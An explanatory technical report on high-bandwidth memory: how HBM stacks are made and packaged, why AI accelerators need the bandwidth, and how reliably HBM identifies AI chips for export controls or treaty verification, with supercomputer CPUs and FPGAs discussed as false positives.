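# High-bandwidth memory as a marker of AI accelerators

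## What high-bandwidth memory is and why AI chips use it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory that sits beside a processor inside the same package, the sealed unit that a manufacturer solders to a circuit board. It consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, built as a stack of dies (thin rectangles of silicon with circuits on them). This arrangement lets the processor exchange far more data with its memory each second than it could with memory elsewhere on the board. Engineers measure this rate, called memory bandwidth, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s).

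The American processor designer AMD began developing HBM in 2008 and brought in the Korean memory maker SK hynix, which built the first HBM chip in 2013. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, published the first HBM standard the same year. The first product to use HBM was AMD's Fiji, a 2015 graphics processor for video games (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). A year later, Nvidia announced the Tesla P100, a data-center processor with HBM. HBM has since become the usual memory for AI accelerators, which are chips designed mainly to train or run AI models in data centers. According to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), most leading AI chips include it, but only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale.

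Nearly all leading AI accelerators use HBM and most other chips do not, so export-control officials, or inspectors under a future treaty, might use it to identify accelerators. How reliable this would be depends on what HBM physically is, when it is added to a chip during manufacturing, and why designers pay for it.

### Inside a stack

A finished unit of HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, usually four, eight, twelve or sixteen, on top of a base die. It is designed to move data over many fairly slow wires instead of a few very fast ones.

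The DRAM dies hold the data. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that run vertically through the silicon, carry signals and power to the upper dies, and tiny solder bumps join the vias of one die to those of the next. The top die has no vias because nothing lies above it. The vias take up room that could otherwise store data. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares an SK hynix HBM3 die, which stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, with a conventional DDR4 die from the same company, which stores 0.296. A memory maker thus gives up almost half the storage on each piece of silicon to stack it.

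The dies also have to be very thin. SK hynix's HBM3 dies measure about 30 micrometers, less than the width of most human hairs. JEDEC capped the height of the whole stack at 720 micrometers for years, then raised the limit to 775, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. The height matters because the stack has to be level with the processor die next to it.

The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and connects the DRAM to the outside. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on computing inside memory, lists its main parts: the interface to the processor's memory controller, a central field of vias that carry signals and power up to the DRAM, and an area for test circuits. Memory makers built base dies with the same process as DRAM until HBM4, when they switched to a logic process, the kind used to make processors. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM*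 (2026), this leaves room for more circuitry in the base die, such as the memory controller or even small computing units.

The bandwidth comes from the wide interface between the base die and the processor. It has 1,024 data lines in the generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, compared with 64 in a module of ordinary server memory. The stack divides these lines into independent channels, 32 in HBM4. Each DRAM die serves only some of the channels, but all the channels can work in parallel, so every line can carry data at once.

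So many wires do not fit on a circuit board, or on the plastic-like organic substrate at the base of a normal chip package. Designers therefore put the processor and the stacks on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, with much finer wiring. The stacks must also sit right at the processor's edge, because longer wires would add delay and use more energy. Patel and colleagues point out that designers can give only two of the four edges to HBM, since the other two carry the chip's links to the rest of the system. Because edge space is limited, designers fit more memory along it by stacking the memory vertically.

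### From the memory plant to the finished chip

The memory maker starts with three kinds of wafer, the silicon discs on which a plant makes many dies at a time. According to the product page *High-bandwidth memory* from Micron, one of the three big suppliers, one kind yields DRAM dies with vias, another yields thicker DRAM dies without vias for the top of the stack, and the third yields base dies. The maker tests the dies and keeps the ones that pass. It then stacks the DRAM dies on the base die, with the thicker die on top to complete the stack and stiffen it. Finally, it tests the completed stack's connections.

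One bad bond can ruin a whole stack of good dies. Patel and colleagues offer a simplified model in which every bond has the same probability of success, so the stack's yield is that probability raised to the number of bonds. At 99 percent per bond, the yield is 92 percent for eight bonds, 89 percent for twelve (the article prints 87, slightly low for its own formula) and 85 percent for sixteen. Real yields fall faster than this as stacks grow. For example, a small tilt that is harmless across a few layers can add up to a defect across twelve.

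What leaves the memory plant is a tested component with no processor attached. Another company has meanwhile made the processor die, and the interposer may come from a third, as AnandTech's *3DFabric* explains in an overview of packaging at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The parts meet at a packaging plant. The best-known process for joining them is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", and the name gives the order of the steps. Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, set them out:

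1. The plant prepares a wafer of interposers, with the wiring already in place.
2. It bonds processor dies and HBM stacks, all of which have passed their tests, side by side onto that wafer. The solder bumps sit 30 to 60 micrometers apart.
3. It cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own processor and stacks.
4. It mounts each module on a package substrate, which connects the module to the circuit board.

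The modules can be large. Hu and colleagues, engineers at TSMC, built a test package with three processor dies and eight HBM stacks on an interposer of about 2,500 square millimeters, three times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC's page on the process, *CoWoS®*, lists three versions with different interposers: a single piece of silicon, a layer of polymer and copper, or a molded layer with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring is densest.

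A chip acquires its HBM only at the bonding step, in the packaging plant. An inspector at the plant that makes processor dies would find no HBM there. The dies have interface circuits for it along their edges, but the inspector would need the design or a good microscope to recognize them. An inspector at the memory plant would see many HBM stacks but couldn't tell from the stacks themselves which processors they will join. To see which memory goes with which processor, an inspector would have to visit the packaging plant or check its records.

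The interposer is a less reliable sign than the stack. In 2026 JEDEC published a standard for a variant, SPHBM4, that puts the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a different base die with 512 data lines. Each line runs four times as fast as in HBM4, so the total bandwidth is the same, and the fewer lines fit on an ordinary organic substrate. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* predicts that the variant will remain a niche product that barely competes with HBM4. If it does spread, some chips will have stacked memory without an interposer, and anyone looking only for interposers would miss them.

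### Generations of HBM

The bandwidth of a stack is the width of its interface times the speed of each data line, or pin. Speeds come in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and a byte has eight bits, so one divides by eight to get gigabytes. JEDEC's HBM4 standard specifies 2,048 pins at up to 8 Gb/s:

2,048 × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s per stack.

The same calculation gives every bandwidth in the table. The capacities for HBM1 and HBM2 are the maximum the specification allowed, while those from HBM2E on are from actual products.

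| Generation | In production | Interface width (bits) | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 | 2015 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 GB/s | up to 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 GB/s | up to 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–460 GB/s | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | 16–24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 8–9.6 | 1.0–1.2 TB/s | 24–36 GB |
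| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8–13 | 2.0–3.3 TB/s | 24–36 GB |
| HBM4E | samples in 2026 | 2,048 | 14–16 | 3.6–4.1 TB/s | 48 GB |

The ranges are wide in the newest rows because memory makers now build memory much faster than the standard specifies. In February, Samsung (2026) began mass production of HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s per pin, nearly 50% faster than JEDEC's figure, and it gives 13 Gb/s as the upper limit. In May, Samsung (2026) shipped samples of HBM4E that run at 14 Gb/s and can reach 16 Gb/s. StorageReview's *SK hynix Ships 12-High HBM4E Samples* reports that SK hynix has sampled a 48 GB version at up to 16 Gb/s. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, writes that Samsung will present a 17 Gb/s version, equivalent to 4.35 TB/s per stack, at a conference in February 2027.

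Bandwidth per stack rose 28-fold from HBM1 to the first HBM4E samples, because the pins became fourteen times faster and the interface twice as wide.

Other kinds of memory use the same DRAM cells with much narrower interfaces. DDR5, the standard memory of servers and desktop computers, comes on plug-in modules with 64 data lines. At 9.2 Gb/s per line, the fastest module speed in JEDEC's current specifications, a module delivers 74 GB/s. LPDDR5X is a low-power type for phones and laptops that some AI servers also use for their general-purpose processors. A package with 64 data lines at a typical 8.5 Gb/s each delivers about 68 GB/s. GDDR7, the memory of graphics cards, has far fewer data lines than HBM but runs each one much faster. A chip with 32 lines at 28 Gb/s each delivers 112 GB/s.

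Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack at its standard speed would take 28 of those DDR5 modules, 30 of the LPDDR5X packages or 18 of the GDDR7 chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has sixteen GDDR7 chips around its processor. They supply 1.8 TB/s and hold 32 GB, slightly less on both counts than one 36 GB HBM4 stack. An AI accelerator may carry eight stacks, and matching those would take well over a hundred GDDR7 chips, which would not fit around a processor.

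### Why AI chips need the bandwidth

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to use essentially all of the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that make up the model. (Some models use only a portion of their weights for each token, but the example below assumes one that uses them all.) The weights are far too many to keep on the processor die, so the chip reads them from memory again for every token.

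A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 GB, and generating one token for one user means reading all 70 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s from five HBM stacks, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second (3,350 / 70). A server CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary data-center computer, might have twelve channels of DDR5. At around 5 Gb/s per pin, they provide roughly 0.5 TB/s in total, enough for about 7 tokens a second. Using more bits per parameter reduces the speed in proportion. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) works through a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, where each token requires reading 140 GB and the speed on either chip would halve.

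The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations. The H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would finish them in 0.07 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a processor with ten times the computing speed and the same memory would be no faster.

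These figures are upper limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured how close four Nvidia chips came to their limits when serving a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4, a small data-center chip with 300 GB/s, reached about 81 percent of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached 27 percent. The H100 has eleven times the L4's peak bandwidth but ran a bit under four times as fast, so bandwidth alone does not determine performance. The gap is probably narrower for a 70-billion-parameter model, because reading the weights takes much longer and fixed delays make up a smaller share of the total time.

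Operators usually group requests from multiple users into a batch, so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio of a chip's operations per second to its memory's bytes per second as the dividing line between work limited by memory and work limited by computation. For the H100 at 8 bits, this ratio is about 590 operations per byte. Serving one user takes two operations per byte, so it would take a batch of around 295 requests to keep the arithmetic units busy.

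Memory capacity usually limits the batch size long before that. For each conversation the chip keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and grows with the length of the text. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the numbers for a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100 with 80 GB of HBM. The weights take 64 GB at 16 bits, leaving 16 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB, so the chip can serve at most eight users at once. At full bandwidth, a lone user would get about 51 tokens a second, while eight users would get about 42 each, or 335 in total. Batching here multiplies the chip's output by more than six and slows each user by less than a fifth, but every additional user requires more memory, as *TileLens* (2026) also stresses.

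The caches need bandwidth as well as space. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per user, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that this part of the work stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size. How much this matters depends on the length of the text. *Who Needs DRAM?* attributes 90 to 99 percent of memory traffic to the weights in typical workloads with small and medium batches. At long contexts, the cache can match or exceed the weights. In the *FlashAccel* example, a single conversation of 64,000 tokens would fill the entire 16 GB. Models that reason at length before they answer and agents that work for hours make long contexts more common.

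Two other kinds of AI work use memory differently. The first is processing the user's prompt before the model answers. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so one pass over the weights serves thousands of them, and computing speed sets the limit. The second is training, which also processes many tokens together at each step but mainly needs memory capacity. A common recipe keeps about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the corrections each step computes for them, and the running averages that smooth those corrections. For 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1,120 GB, the full memory of fourteen H100s, before counting any intermediate results. Training still needs bandwidth too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and Patel and colleagues note that a large part of this is the same token-by-token generation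 as in everyday use.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) observes that memory bandwidth improves more slowly than computing speed, which raises the batch size a chip must reach to keep its arithmetic units occupied. Designers have responded by using newer generations of HBM, with more and taller stacks. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, came with up to 80 GB of HBM. Its successors in the Blackwell generation carry 192 GB at 8 TB/s, enough bandwidth for about 114 tokens a second in the 70 GB example. Nvidia's plans for the Rubin Ultra, as Patel and colleagues described them in 2025, called for a terabyte.

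### HBM as a marker

A marker is a physical feature, visible during manufacture, that an observer can use to sort AI accelerators from other chips. It helps anyone who wants to count or restrict accelerators without relying on their makers' declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows the need for a marker because it has separate rules for advanced chips that are not AI chips but leaves the definition of an AI chip to a future annex. Under the draft, an international body would monitor AI chip production from the fabrication of HBM and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how such monitoring could work, with documents that follow each component along the supply chain, inspectors and cameras in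 the plants, and audits of inventories. HBM stacks suit this kind of tracking because they are separate, countable parts that usually pass from one company to another.

US export rules for processors start from calculated speed instead. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is the rules' measure of a chip's computing speed: its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. TPP gets closer than HBM to what regulators care about, but nobody can see it by looking at a package. An inspector needs the maker's specifications or a working chip to test. (The separate US control on HBM uses another measure again, bandwidth divided by area.)

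The case for HBM as a marker rests largely on its price. AI Frontiers estimates that HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* finds that its price per gigabyte has risen over time while that of ordinary DRAM has fallen over the long run. Designers therefore have a strong reason to use DDR5 if it is fast enough for their chip, so HBM on a package is good evidence that the chip needed a lot of bandwidth. It is weaker evidence that the chip is meant for AI, because other work needs bandwidth too. Micron advertises HBM4 for simulating the Earth's atmosphere as well as for AI, and the first chip with HBM was a graphics processor for video games.

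Identifying AI accelerators by their high-bandwidth memory can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a chip that has this memory but is not an AI accelerator, and AMD's Fiji is an early example. False positives inflate the count of accelerators and burden companies that have nothing to do with AI. A false negative is an AI accelerator without high-bandwidth memory, such as one built around GDDR memory. This method misses such chips, so a developer who wanted to escape notice would try to build them.

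A made-up example shows how the two errors affect a count. Suppose a country produces 1,000 advanced chips, of which 900 carry HBM. Of those 900, 880 are accelerators and 20 are false positives. Of the 100 chips without HBM, 40 are accelerators, all of them false negatives. An inspector who counts every chip with HBM as an accelerator would be right 98 percent of the time (880 of 900) and would find 96 percent of all accelerators (880 of 920). Either percentage can change a great deal without changing the other. If the country built another 500 accelerators without HBM, the inspector would still be right 98 percent of the time but would miss more than a third of all accelerators.

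## Supercomputer processors and FPGAs that carry HBM

Apart from router chips, the false positives are gaming cards that AMD sold in the late 2010s, CPUs for scientific supercomputers, and FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips differ from AI accelerators most clearly in how much arithmetic they can do. An inspector who also knows a chip's arithmetic capacity can rule out most of these false positives, but may wrongly rule out some real accelerators. The GPUs in scientific supercomputers are harder to classify because AI developers can use the same ones.

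### Graphics cards

AMD's Fiji graphics processor went on sale on June 24, 2015 in the Radeon R9 Fury X, a $649 card. *AMD's Next Generation GPU and High Bandwidth Memory Architecture* (Macri, 2015) lists a processor die of 596 square millimeters, 4 GB of HBM and a 4,096-bit interface, which implies four stacks. At 1 Gb/s per line, the stacks supply 512 GB/s. According to AnandTech's *The AMD Radeon R9 Fury X Review*, AMD's previous top card, the R9 290X, had 512 lines of GDDR5 at 5 Gb/s each, which gave it 320 GB/s. The Fury X therefore had 60 percent more bandwidth than the R9 290X, with the same 4 GB of memory.

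AMD stayed with HBM for its Vega cards of 2017. PC Perspective's *AMD a little too far ahead of the curve again* (2017) attributes part of AMD's trouble with that generation to HBM, which cost more to produce and was harder to build into a product. Nvidia and Intel benefited from what SK hynix, Samsung and TSMC had learned by making the first generation of HBM, and put HBM2 into data-center chips. Those chips sell for enough to absorb the cost of the memory, but mainstream gaming cards do not. PCGamesN saw the price of HBM2 as a severe obstacle to using it in the successors of AMD's cheaper cards.

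By December 2017 AMD was working on a controller for GDDR6, the next generation of ordinary graphics memory. PC Perspective's *AMD working on GDDR6 memory controller for future graphics cards* (2017) expected it in gaming cards by late 2018 or early 2019, which was slightly too early. AMD released its last gaming card with HBM, the Radeon VII, in February 2019, and its new cards that summer used GDDR6. Gamers lost little by the change, and the GDDR7 on an RTX 5090 now delivers three and a half times Fiji's bandwidth.

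### Why simulations need bandwidth

A program that simulates air flowing around a car divides the air into cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as pressure and velocity. At every time step, it recomputes each cell's numbers from the previous values in that cell and its neighbors. With a hundred million cells, the data far exceed the processor's cache (the small, fast memory on the die), so the processor has to fetch them from main memory at every step. It performs only a few operations on each number before it needs the next. Generating text for a single user is similar, with a model's weights in place of the cells' numbers.

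The lattice Boltzmann method, a way of simulating fluids, moves a lot of data to and from memory. A common version stores 19 numbers per cell, each taking 8 bytes. A cube with 1,000 cells along each edge therefore takes 152 GB, and each time step reads and writes all of it. With a memory bandwidth of 1 TB/s, a step takes at least 0.3 seconds, however fast the arithmetic is.

Many simulations also have to solve very large systems of equations in which each unknown depends on only a few others. The matrix for such a system is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. A sparse solver stores only the nonzero entries, typically with 8 bytes for the value and 4 for its position. It uses each entry for one multiplication and one addition, so it needs 12 bytes for two operations, or 6 bytes per operation.

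No large computer supplies anything close to that. Sato (2020) gives 0.5 bytes per operation for Japan's K supercomputer and 0.33 for its successor, Fugaku. A Fugaku processor can perform 3,072 billion 64-bit operations a second, but in a sparse solver its 1,024 GB/s of HBM bandwidth can supply data for only about 170 billion, less than 6 percent of the peak. Eight channels of DDR4, the standard server memory when Fugaku was built, would have provided about 205 GB/s and cut the figure to just over 1 percent.

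Batching, which eases the same limit for a chatbot, doesn't help here because a solver usually applies its matrix to one set of numbers at a time and needs the result as its next input.

Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI* gives two benchmark scores for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. On a test that solves dense equations, where the processor uses each number many times after fetching it, 87 percent of the machine achieved 1.012 exaflops, or about a million trillion operations a second. On a test built around a sparse solver, 39 percent of the machine achieved 5,612 teraflops (trillions of operations a second). Per node, or individual computer within the machine, the sparse score is about one eightieth of the dense one. Memory is only part of the cause, because the sparse test also depends on how quickly the nodes exchange data, but a buyer with this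 kind of work has good reason to pay for bandwidth first.

### CPUs for supercomputers

**Fujitsu A64FX.** Fugaku is probably the largest false positive at a single site, measured by number of HBM stacks. It runs entirely on the A64FX, a general-purpose CPU that Fujitsu designed for it. Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku CPU A64FX Realizing High Performance, High-Density Packaging, and Low Power* (2020) describes 48 computing cores in four groups, with each group connected directly to its own stack of HBM2. The four stacks hold 32 GB in total and are the chip's only main memory, which is unusual for a CPU.

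Fugaku has 158,976 of these processors, according to *About Fugaku* from RIKEN, the research institute that runs the machine. Each processor has four stacks, for a total of 635,904. Nvidia's H100 has five, so an observer who saw only the stacks might mistake them for the memory of about 127,000 H100s. The stack sizes would be a hint that they were for a different chip, since Fugaku's hold 8 GB each and the H100's hold 16 GB. Fujitsu (2023) also offers the A64FX in a commercial supercomputer, the PRIMEHPC FX1000, so Fugaku's count is a minimum for the total number of A64FX processors.

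An A64FX would have looked much like an accelerator of its time at the packaging plant. TSMC made the large die with its 7-nanometer process, and the package combined it with four HBM stacks, the same number as in Nvidia's Tesla P100.

**Intel Xeon Max.** Intel added HBM to a standard server CPU. According to Intel's configuration guide (2023), the Xeon Max has four stacks of HBM2E with eight DRAM dies each, 64 GB in total, and keeps the usual eight channels for DDR5. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel Fires Up Xeon Max CPUs, GPUs To Rival AMD, Nvidia* puts the HBM's bandwidth at around 1 TB/s and the DDR5's at 307 GB/s.

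A server's operator chooses among three ways of combining the two:

- In HBM-only mode the server has no DDR5 at all. Programs run unchanged, but they and the operating system have to fit into 64 GB per processor, a little over 1 GB per core.
- In flat mode the HBM and the DDR5 form two separate pools. The programmer decides which data go into the fast one, which usually means changing the program or the command that starts it.
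- In cache mode the hardware keeps copies of recently used DDR5 data in the HBM. Programs need no changes, but their data may crowd each other out of the HBM, because each address in the DDR5 has only one place in the HBM where its copy can go.

The choice depends on a setting that the server reads at startup and on whether DDR5 modules are installed. It doesn't change the package, so an inspector at the packaging plant would count four stacks in every case.

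Aurora is a useful test of HBM as a marker of AI accelerators because its nodes contain both Xeon Max CPUs and GPUs, and both carry HBM. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora System Overview* lists 21,248 CPUs and 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max units, formerly called Ponte Vecchio. Intel specifies eight HBM2E controllers per GPU, and each controller serves one stack.

| Aurora | Processors | Stacks per processor | Total stacks | Share of stacks |
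|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Max CPUs | 21,248 | 4 | 84,992 | 14% |
| GPU Max | 63,744 | 8 | 509,952 | 86% |

CPUs make up a quarter of the packages with HBM in Aurora but hold only a seventh of the stacks. Counting stacks would therefore give a smaller error in estimating Aurora's computing power than counting packages.

**NEC's SX-Aurora TSUBASA** is a line of vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. NEC sells them on plug-in cards, and they are unrelated to Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. The first version came with six stacks of HBM2, totaling 48 GB. That is more stacks than an H100 has, but NEC designed the chip mainly for weather, climate and engineering codes, so the number of stacks on a package doesn't reliably show what it is for.

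**AMD's custom EPYC.** The newest of these CPUs is a version of AMD's EPYC server processor with HBM, which customers can rent but not buy. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has offered it in HBv5 machines since November 2025. Lockwood's *Azure HBv5* describes a node with four processors, 400 to 450 GB of HBM3 and no DDR memory. Microsoft makes 432 GB available to customers, or 108 GB per processor. The largest HBM3 stacks hold 24 GB, so each processor must have at least five stacks. The chip appears to be the MI300C, a variant of AMD's MI300 accelerator with CPU dies in place of the GPU dies. If so, the two packages have the same memory and much the same outline, and an inspector would need to know which dies each contains to tell them apart.

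Rastegari, Kovouri and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Scalability of Azure HBv5-series Virtual Machines*, measured a bandwidth of 6.6 TB/s for the whole node, about nine times that of a server with two standard EPYCs of the same generation. Half of this advantage comes from having four processors instead of two. They then ran common scientific programs on HBv5 and on its predecessor, HBv4:

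| Program | Field | Speed relative to HBv4 | Cost of the job relative to HBv4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAM | Fluid dynamics | 4.8× | 57% |
| Palabos | Fluid dynamics (lattice Boltzmann) | 4.4× | 62% |
| Ansys Fluent | Fluid dynamics | 3.4× | 81% |
| WRF | Weather | 3.3× | 84% |
| NAMD | Molecular dynamics | 2.2× | 126% |

NAMD serves as a counterexample because computing speed, not memory, limits it. It still runs 2.2 times as fast on HBv5, so only gains beyond that fairly measure what the bandwidth contributes. Multiplying speed by cost gives roughly 2.75 in every row, which must be the ratio of the two machines' hourly prices. A program therefore has to run at least 2.75 times as fast on HBv5 to be worth moving, and NAMD doesn't. Customers whose programs aren't limited by bandwidth thus have a reason to avoid HBM, even when someone else has already built the machine.

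Microsoft doesn't seem to be extending HBM to the rest of its CPU machines. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced two new series with AMD's next EPYC processors, one for preparing data and coordinating AI agents and the other for chip design and scientific simulation. The announcement doesn't mention HBM, and the memory sizes almost rule it out as the main memory, because 4 TB would take about 111 stacks of 36 GB. For the second series, Microsoft relies on a large cache stacked on the processor, which reduces how often the processor has to access memory but doesn't make each access faster.

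**Other countries' designs.** European and Indian projects have also designed CPUs with HBM. The French company SiPearl gave its Rhea1 four stacks, and India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing planned HBM3 for its AUM processor. The volumes are small by AI standards. SiPearl's first big order is for a section of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer with about 1,300 nodes of two processors each, or some 10,000 stacks.

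China appears to have built very large scientific supercomputers without HBM. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* discusses two from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, that appear to use DDR4 with processors made on a 14-nanometer process. Both are in Aurora's class. The same article says China almost certainly meant to use HBM in the machines it planned for 2025 and 2026, before the United States restricted exports of the memory. Chinese designers therefore seem to have used DDR4 because of constraints more than by preference.

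### FPGAs

An FPGA contains a large array of small logic blocks, and the customer decides how they connect by loading a configuration file. An FPGA is slower than a chip made for one purpose, but the customer avoids paying for a new chip design and can change the configuration later. FPGAs suit equipment that sells in small numbers and stays in service for a long time. Most use ordinary DRAM on the circuit board, but the two leading suppliers, AMD and Altera, have each sold versions with HBM for customers who need more memory bandwidth.

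Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, introduced its Virtex UltraScale+ HBM in 2018 with up to 16 GB. Xilinx (2021) then announced Versal HBM for data centers and network operators, with 32 GB of HBM2E and 820 GB/s of bandwidth, which matches two 16 GB stacks. Altera, which was part of Intel for most of this period, offered up to 16 GB of HBM2 in its Stratix 10 MX and in the Stratix 10 NX, a sister model with extra arithmetic blocks for AI. Altera's current model, the Agilex 7 M-Series, went into production in 2025 with the same HBM capacity and bandwidth as Versal HBM.

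Altera intends the M-Series for several uses outside AI. Firewalls need a deep buffer to hold traffic during inspection, 8K broadcast equipment has to move huge quantities of image data from the sensor, and test equipment for 800-gigabit Ethernet must handle data at the full speed of the link. Altera also lists generative AI in data centers, and the only customer in its announcement is Positron, an AI company that uses the M-Series to run large language models. Positron's founder, Thomas Sohmers, reports that its systems use over 93 percent of the available memory bandwidth, compared with 10 to 30 percent for typical GPU systems, and deliver 3.5 times as much performance per dollar as leading GPUs.

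That comparison is a supplier's advertisement, and using percentages favors the FPGA. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* measured an H100 using 27 percent of its bandwidth, which is within Sohmers's range. But that is about 900 GB/s, more than the roughly 760 GB/s the M-Series reaches at 93 percent of its HBM bandwidth. Positron therefore has to argue for FPGAs on price and power instead of speed.

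The FPGA in Positron's servers is the same part that another customer puts in a firewall. Customers load the configuration long after the chip has left the packaging plant, so an inspector can't tell the two uses apart during manufacture. Altera didn't design the M-Series mainly for AI, so it counts as a false positive, but some units are used as AI accelerators. A tally of accelerators would miss those units if it left out FPGAs, and including FPGAs would add chips used in firewalls to the count.

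The problem may shrink by itself, because AI demand is leaving less HBM for FPGAs. Accelerator designers move to a new generation of HBM about every two years, and memory makers then stop producing the old one, but FPGA customers may want the same part for 10 or 20 years. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Pivots From HBM to LPDDR5X For New Versal Premium Gen 2*, memory makers were winding down HBM2E to free production lines for HBM3, and AMD began to discontinue the Versal HBM series barely two years after it entered production. AMD's *Product Discontinuation Notice for Versal HBM Adaptive SoCs* is dated September 29, 2025. AMD accepted final orders until June 30, 2026, and only "subject to material availability", according to the notice as quoted in TechRadar's *AMD abandons HBM for inferior LPDDR5x*. TechRadar adds that AMD gives its own AI accelerators priority for the HBM it can get.

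On the day orders closed, AMD (2026) announced a replacement with up to 32 GB of LPDDR5X in the package. It delivers 288 GB/s, about a third of Versal HBM's bandwidth, but AMD promises more than 15 years of support and explicitly presents this as protection from HBM's short product cycles. The new part also doesn't need TSMC's CoWoS process because, according to ServeTheHome, LPDDR5X requires only conventional organic packaging. AMD plans volume shipments for the second half of 2027.

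Intel had already discontinued the 16 GB versions of the Stratix 10 MX and NX. Intel (2023) gave customers until March 2024 to place final orders and offered no replacement. It scheduled the last shipments for March 2029, so an observer could still see new deliveries for years. Intel gave no reason in the notice, so the discontinuation is weaker evidence of a shortage than AMD's case.

The Agilex 7 M-Series is still on sale, with an expected life up to 2035. Altera (2026) extended the supply of its Agilex family to 2045 but left out the models with HBM2E because of the memory's shorter lifecycle.

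### Adding a check on computing speed

Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US measure of computing speed, is the obvious second check. For a chip that handles several number formats, the one with the highest result counts. RIKEN's figures make this easy for the A64FX, because halving the bit length doubles the number of operations and every format gives the same answer. At the higher of Fugaku's two clock speeds, each processor performs 13.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

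13.5 × 16 = 216.

The H100's TPP is about 15,800, or 73 times that of the A64FX, so even a crude TPP threshold would exclude the A64FX. All of Fugaku's processors together have the TPP of roughly 2,200 H100s but enough HBM stacks for 127,000.

Xeon Max scores higher because it has matrix units, circuits for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI. Intel lists AI among the chip's intended uses, along with simulation, databases and drug discovery. Each core's matrix unit can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. Lenovo lists the top model with 56 cores, a base clock of 1.9 GHz and a maximum of 3.5 GHz, so its TPP is between 1,740 and 3,210, depending on the clock speed. The upper figure is a generous estimate because a CPU can rarely run all its cores at the maximum speed.

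The table adds several GPUs. The figures for the A100 and AMD's MI250X come from AnandTech, and the figures for the GPU Max come from Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX | 1.0 TB/s | 13.5 at 16 bits | 216 |
| Intel Xeon Max 9480 | 1.0 TB/s | 218–401 at 8 bits | 1,740–3,210 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 148 at 16 bits | 2,370 |
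| Nvidia A100 | 2.0 TB/s | 312 at 16 bits | 4,990 |
| AMD MI250X | 3.2 TB/s | 383 at 16 bits | 6,130 |
| Intel GPU Max 1550 | 3.3 TB/s | 839 at 16 bits | 13,420 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 989 at 16 bits | 15,820 |

The US rules for processors include a TPP threshold of 4,800, which would exclude the two CPUs and the FPGAs but keep the A100. Intel advertised 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the Stratix 10 NX, the FPGA model with extra AI blocks, which gives it a TPP of about 1,140.

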